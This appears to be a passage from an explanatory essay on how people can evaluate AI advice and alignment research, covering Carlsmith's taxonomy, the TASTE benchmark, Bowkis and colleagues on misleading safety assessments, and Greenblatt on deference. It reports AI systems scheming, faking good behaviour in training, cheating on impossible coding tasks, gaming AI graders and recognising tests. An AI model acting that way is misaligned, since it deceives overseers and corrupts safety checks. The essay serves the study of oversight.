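Advice can also depend on what people care about. Suppose a flood barrier costs £1 billion today and will prevent £5 billion of damage in 50 years. If the government discounts future benefits by 1% a year, preventing that damage is worth about £3 billion today, well above the cost of the barrier. At 4%, it is worth about £0.7 billion, which is less than the barrier costs. The right rate depends partly on how much people alive now owe to people alive in 50 years, which engineers can't measure, so two advisers could agree on every fact and still recommend opposite things.

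A reader who notices the premise can ask for the result at several rates and learn that the answer changes at about 3.3%. The government could then make the value judgement itself and leave only the engineering to the adviser. This gets harder with more premises, since ten premises with three reasonable settings each give 59,049 combinations. This approach also assumes that people know what they value, and Wentworth doubted that they do, even for refrigerators.

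A more capable adviser could list the premises of its advice more completely, or it could choose them so skillfully that nobody notices. Greater capability doesn't determine which premises are right.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if nobody has realistic access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by arguing. They think people can judge arguments on such questions more reliably than they can judge conclusions. One of their 951 rated critiques is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, may still require a voter who likes two candidates almost equally to think strategically. Four raters all considered this critique essentially correct and gave it overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1.

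People can therefore agree on how good an objection is without agreeing on the best voting system. But a government has to choose a system, which means deciding how much each argument matters. People who accept the same six arguments on one side and five on the other can still disagree about that.

### Ordering research by how people can check it

Alignment research is the best-studied example of advice that is hard to check, and developers want AI to do much of it. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that many of the tasks people want AI to do to manage AI risks lack practical feedback from experiments.

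The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured score improves | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a model fakes good behaviour in training |
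| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger |

The order doesn't depend on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have been much worse at reaching agreement than in the sciences.

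AI systems already do well on tasks with a clear score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. It warns that such measurements are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. Even work with a clear score can therefore depend on an unscored judgement about how good the proxy is, which takes conceptual research.

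Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist could work through its claims (output) or check the reputations of the professors who wrote it and its peer review (process). Evaluating an AI's process means finding out whether the AI is the kind of system whose advice people should defer to.

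Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent anything so good. Suppose an innocent person would give such an account half the time and an ordinary guilty person 5% of the time. The account then multiplies the odds of innocence by ten. If Bob were a brilliant suspect who could give such an account half the time even when guilty, it would leave the odds unchanged. Checking an argument can therefore lose its value as the adviser improves, even if the checker reads just as carefully.

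### Misleading assessments without any intent to deceive

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research done by AI could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to mislead them. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. The plan ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

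The concern here is with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give up the idea.

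Physicists could be wrong for decades without disaster, but if an assessment of a dangerous AI is too optimistic, people may not find out until the catastrophe it was supposed to rule out happens.

Training on human approval could also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's research contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 50 in total. If training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch only 9 of them. The total has halved, but the number of errors that get past review has only fallen from 50 to 41. Anyone who judged progress by the number of errors reviewers found would think that errors had fallen by 82%.

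Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research. An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it was in a test. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may rely on concepts people don't have.

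The second problem arises when people combine results. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and one sound paper would be enough. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least one in ten. Reviewers could correctly estimate each paper's chance of error and still underestimate the chance that all ten are wrong by a factor of a million.

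If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't do so would become unreliable at once.

The argument is convincing about the direction of these effects but doesn't show their size. Some of its evidence comes from errors that people caught, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This shows that AI systems produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it. Human research also has shared assumptions and undetected errors, and nobody has measured how much worse these problems are in AI research.

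### How well experts and models judge research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers would. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

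The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had given scores at least two points apart and reported strong confidence. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. (A stricter comparison, using only cases where the same person had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.)

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The other models' results were not distinguishably better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Models seemed to favour whichever proposal answered the question most directly, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance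 not to focus on this.

General ability doesn't reliably carry over to this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on other tests, and no model came close to the researchers' estimated 77%.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model that had better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them, just as it would on the physics calculations.

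A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* also objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Perhaps neither gave a considered opinion.

### What limited agreement means for the check

The researchers agreed far less often before Baig and colleagues selected the clear cases. When they worked alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help: agreement between people from different pairs was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, about 18% of the total.

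Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be on average. Whenever two experts disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong. If they disagree 47% of the time, their average accuracy can't exceed 76.5%, and reaches that only if they are right every time they agree. If each is right with probability *c* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)², which implies a lower accuracy.

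| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of each, if errors are independent | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (all judgements, working alone) | 62% | 76.5% |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% | 84% |
| 77% (pairs selected for the test) | 87% | 88.5% |

These figures assume that experts do better than chance. Agreement alone can't establish that, because two people who share a mistake also agree.

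On the first row's figures, an adviser who was right 63% of the time would be past the threshold for a single expert working alone. If the experts' errors were independent, a majority vote of about 43 of them would be right 95% of the time and could check a much better adviser. But researchers in a small field read the same papers and learn from the same people, so 43 of them would be worth far fewer than 43 independent opinions.

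Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 37% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, an unclear question or not knowing earlier work. More time and better writing would fix most of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that experiments might eventually settle, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

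No experiment would settle that last group. Two researchers may agree that one project has a 10% chance of a major result and another a 60% chance of a minor one, and still prefer different projects. If neither is mistaken, there is no right answer to check the advice against, and an expert who rejects the AI's advice may just have different priorities. A panel could still choose a project, but it would be deciding what to aim for rather than verifying the AI's advice.

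### Using research people can check to improve the rest

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, but doesn't think developers have to solve that problem first. He would begin by automating empirical alignment research, which people can judge about as well as they judge biology or physics. Developers would then use a huge amount of this automated research to test ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

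Researchers could take recent results in string theory that an AI has never seen, and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the AI's help. If a method of debate or questioning led these physicists to the right results, that would be evidence that the method helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a small civilisation, where researchers could try every policy and see its effects.

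Researchers could rerun the simulation with the rejected option, which is impossible with real policy. A government can find out whether an AI correctly predicted inflation under the policy it adopted, but never whether the AI was right about inflation under the alternative. An adviser could therefore have an excellent record of predicting the results of adopted policies and still be wrong about which policy to choose.

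To evaluate the process, researchers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where nobody can check its answers. This assumes that nothing important changes between levels 2 and 3. Bowkis and colleagues give an example where the assumption could fail. If developers train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, they may hope it also becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI learns to predict a flawed measurement, and nobody can score its new tests to detect the problem.

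They also doubt that breaking a question into smaller ones would be enough. If "is this system safe?" is broken into questions such as "how relevant is this experiment to the danger?", experts may still disagree about the answers. And the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, whereas most proposed methods combine answers using simple rules.

Carlsmith's plan calls for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is a lower goal than many critics assume. Work at that level should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman work. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can reach this point without a major conceptual advance that they can't test. The plan still assumes that methods that work on string theory also work on questions without known answers, and that an AI isn't behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Carlsmith treats scheming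 as a separate problem and says it would require a higher standard of evaluation. He also warns that people may not have enough time.

### What deferring would require

If the checks can't be made good enough, people could decide to rely on the AI. Ryan Greenblatt describes what that would take in an essay on deference for Redwood Research. In full deference, AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions, and people couldn't stop them if they turned out to be hostile.

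The systems would have to be free of scheming and pursue people's interests on large, open-ended tasks that nobody can check. They would also need good judgement where feedback is poor, and would have to keep all these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work. People would keep the power to correct the systems and control over long-term decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

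Greenblatt thinks the first systems need only be good enough to improve their own judgement and make their successors more trustworthy, so that the situation gets safer with each generation. He tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that such systems could manage the risks, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside threats. But he isn't certain that this self-correcting process exists, and says nobody really knows how good a start it needs. He suggests aiming for the judgement of top human experts, even though they disagree strongly about what to do.

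He would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. This reverses the usual argument that more capable advisers deserve more deference.

Current models seem poorly suited to the role. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task drawn from its work. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and thinks it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's opinion, but the model he describes can solve extremely hard problems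 and still lacks the judgement Greenblatt considers essential.

Greenblatt would decide whether systems were ready mainly by testing their behaviour. He assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, tampering with training data, and anything else that would make the tests badly misleading. Even then, developers would have to infer how the systems will behave on tasks they can't check from how they behave on tasks they can. Carlsmith's plan relies on the same inference, but a mistake in Greenblatt's would be much harder to reverse.

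Leaving decisions about values to humans also assumes that people can separate those decisions from strategy. Suppose an AI in charge of strategy must decide whether to delay a new system by six months. The delay would lower the risk of a catastrophe from 3% to 2% but also delay new medical treatments. The choice depends on how many lives now are worth a one-percentage-point reduction in that risk. People could settle that in advance, but they would have to foresee the question, and they would depend on the AI for both percentages.

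People could defer to AI systems on technical safety work while still making the strategic choices themselves, until a later generation of systems was good enough to make those too. But people would eventually be much slower than the systems, which would have to wait for their decisions. Greenblatt thinks developers should hand over control once their best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives. He notes that if they are running out of time, that point could come while deferring is still extremely risky.
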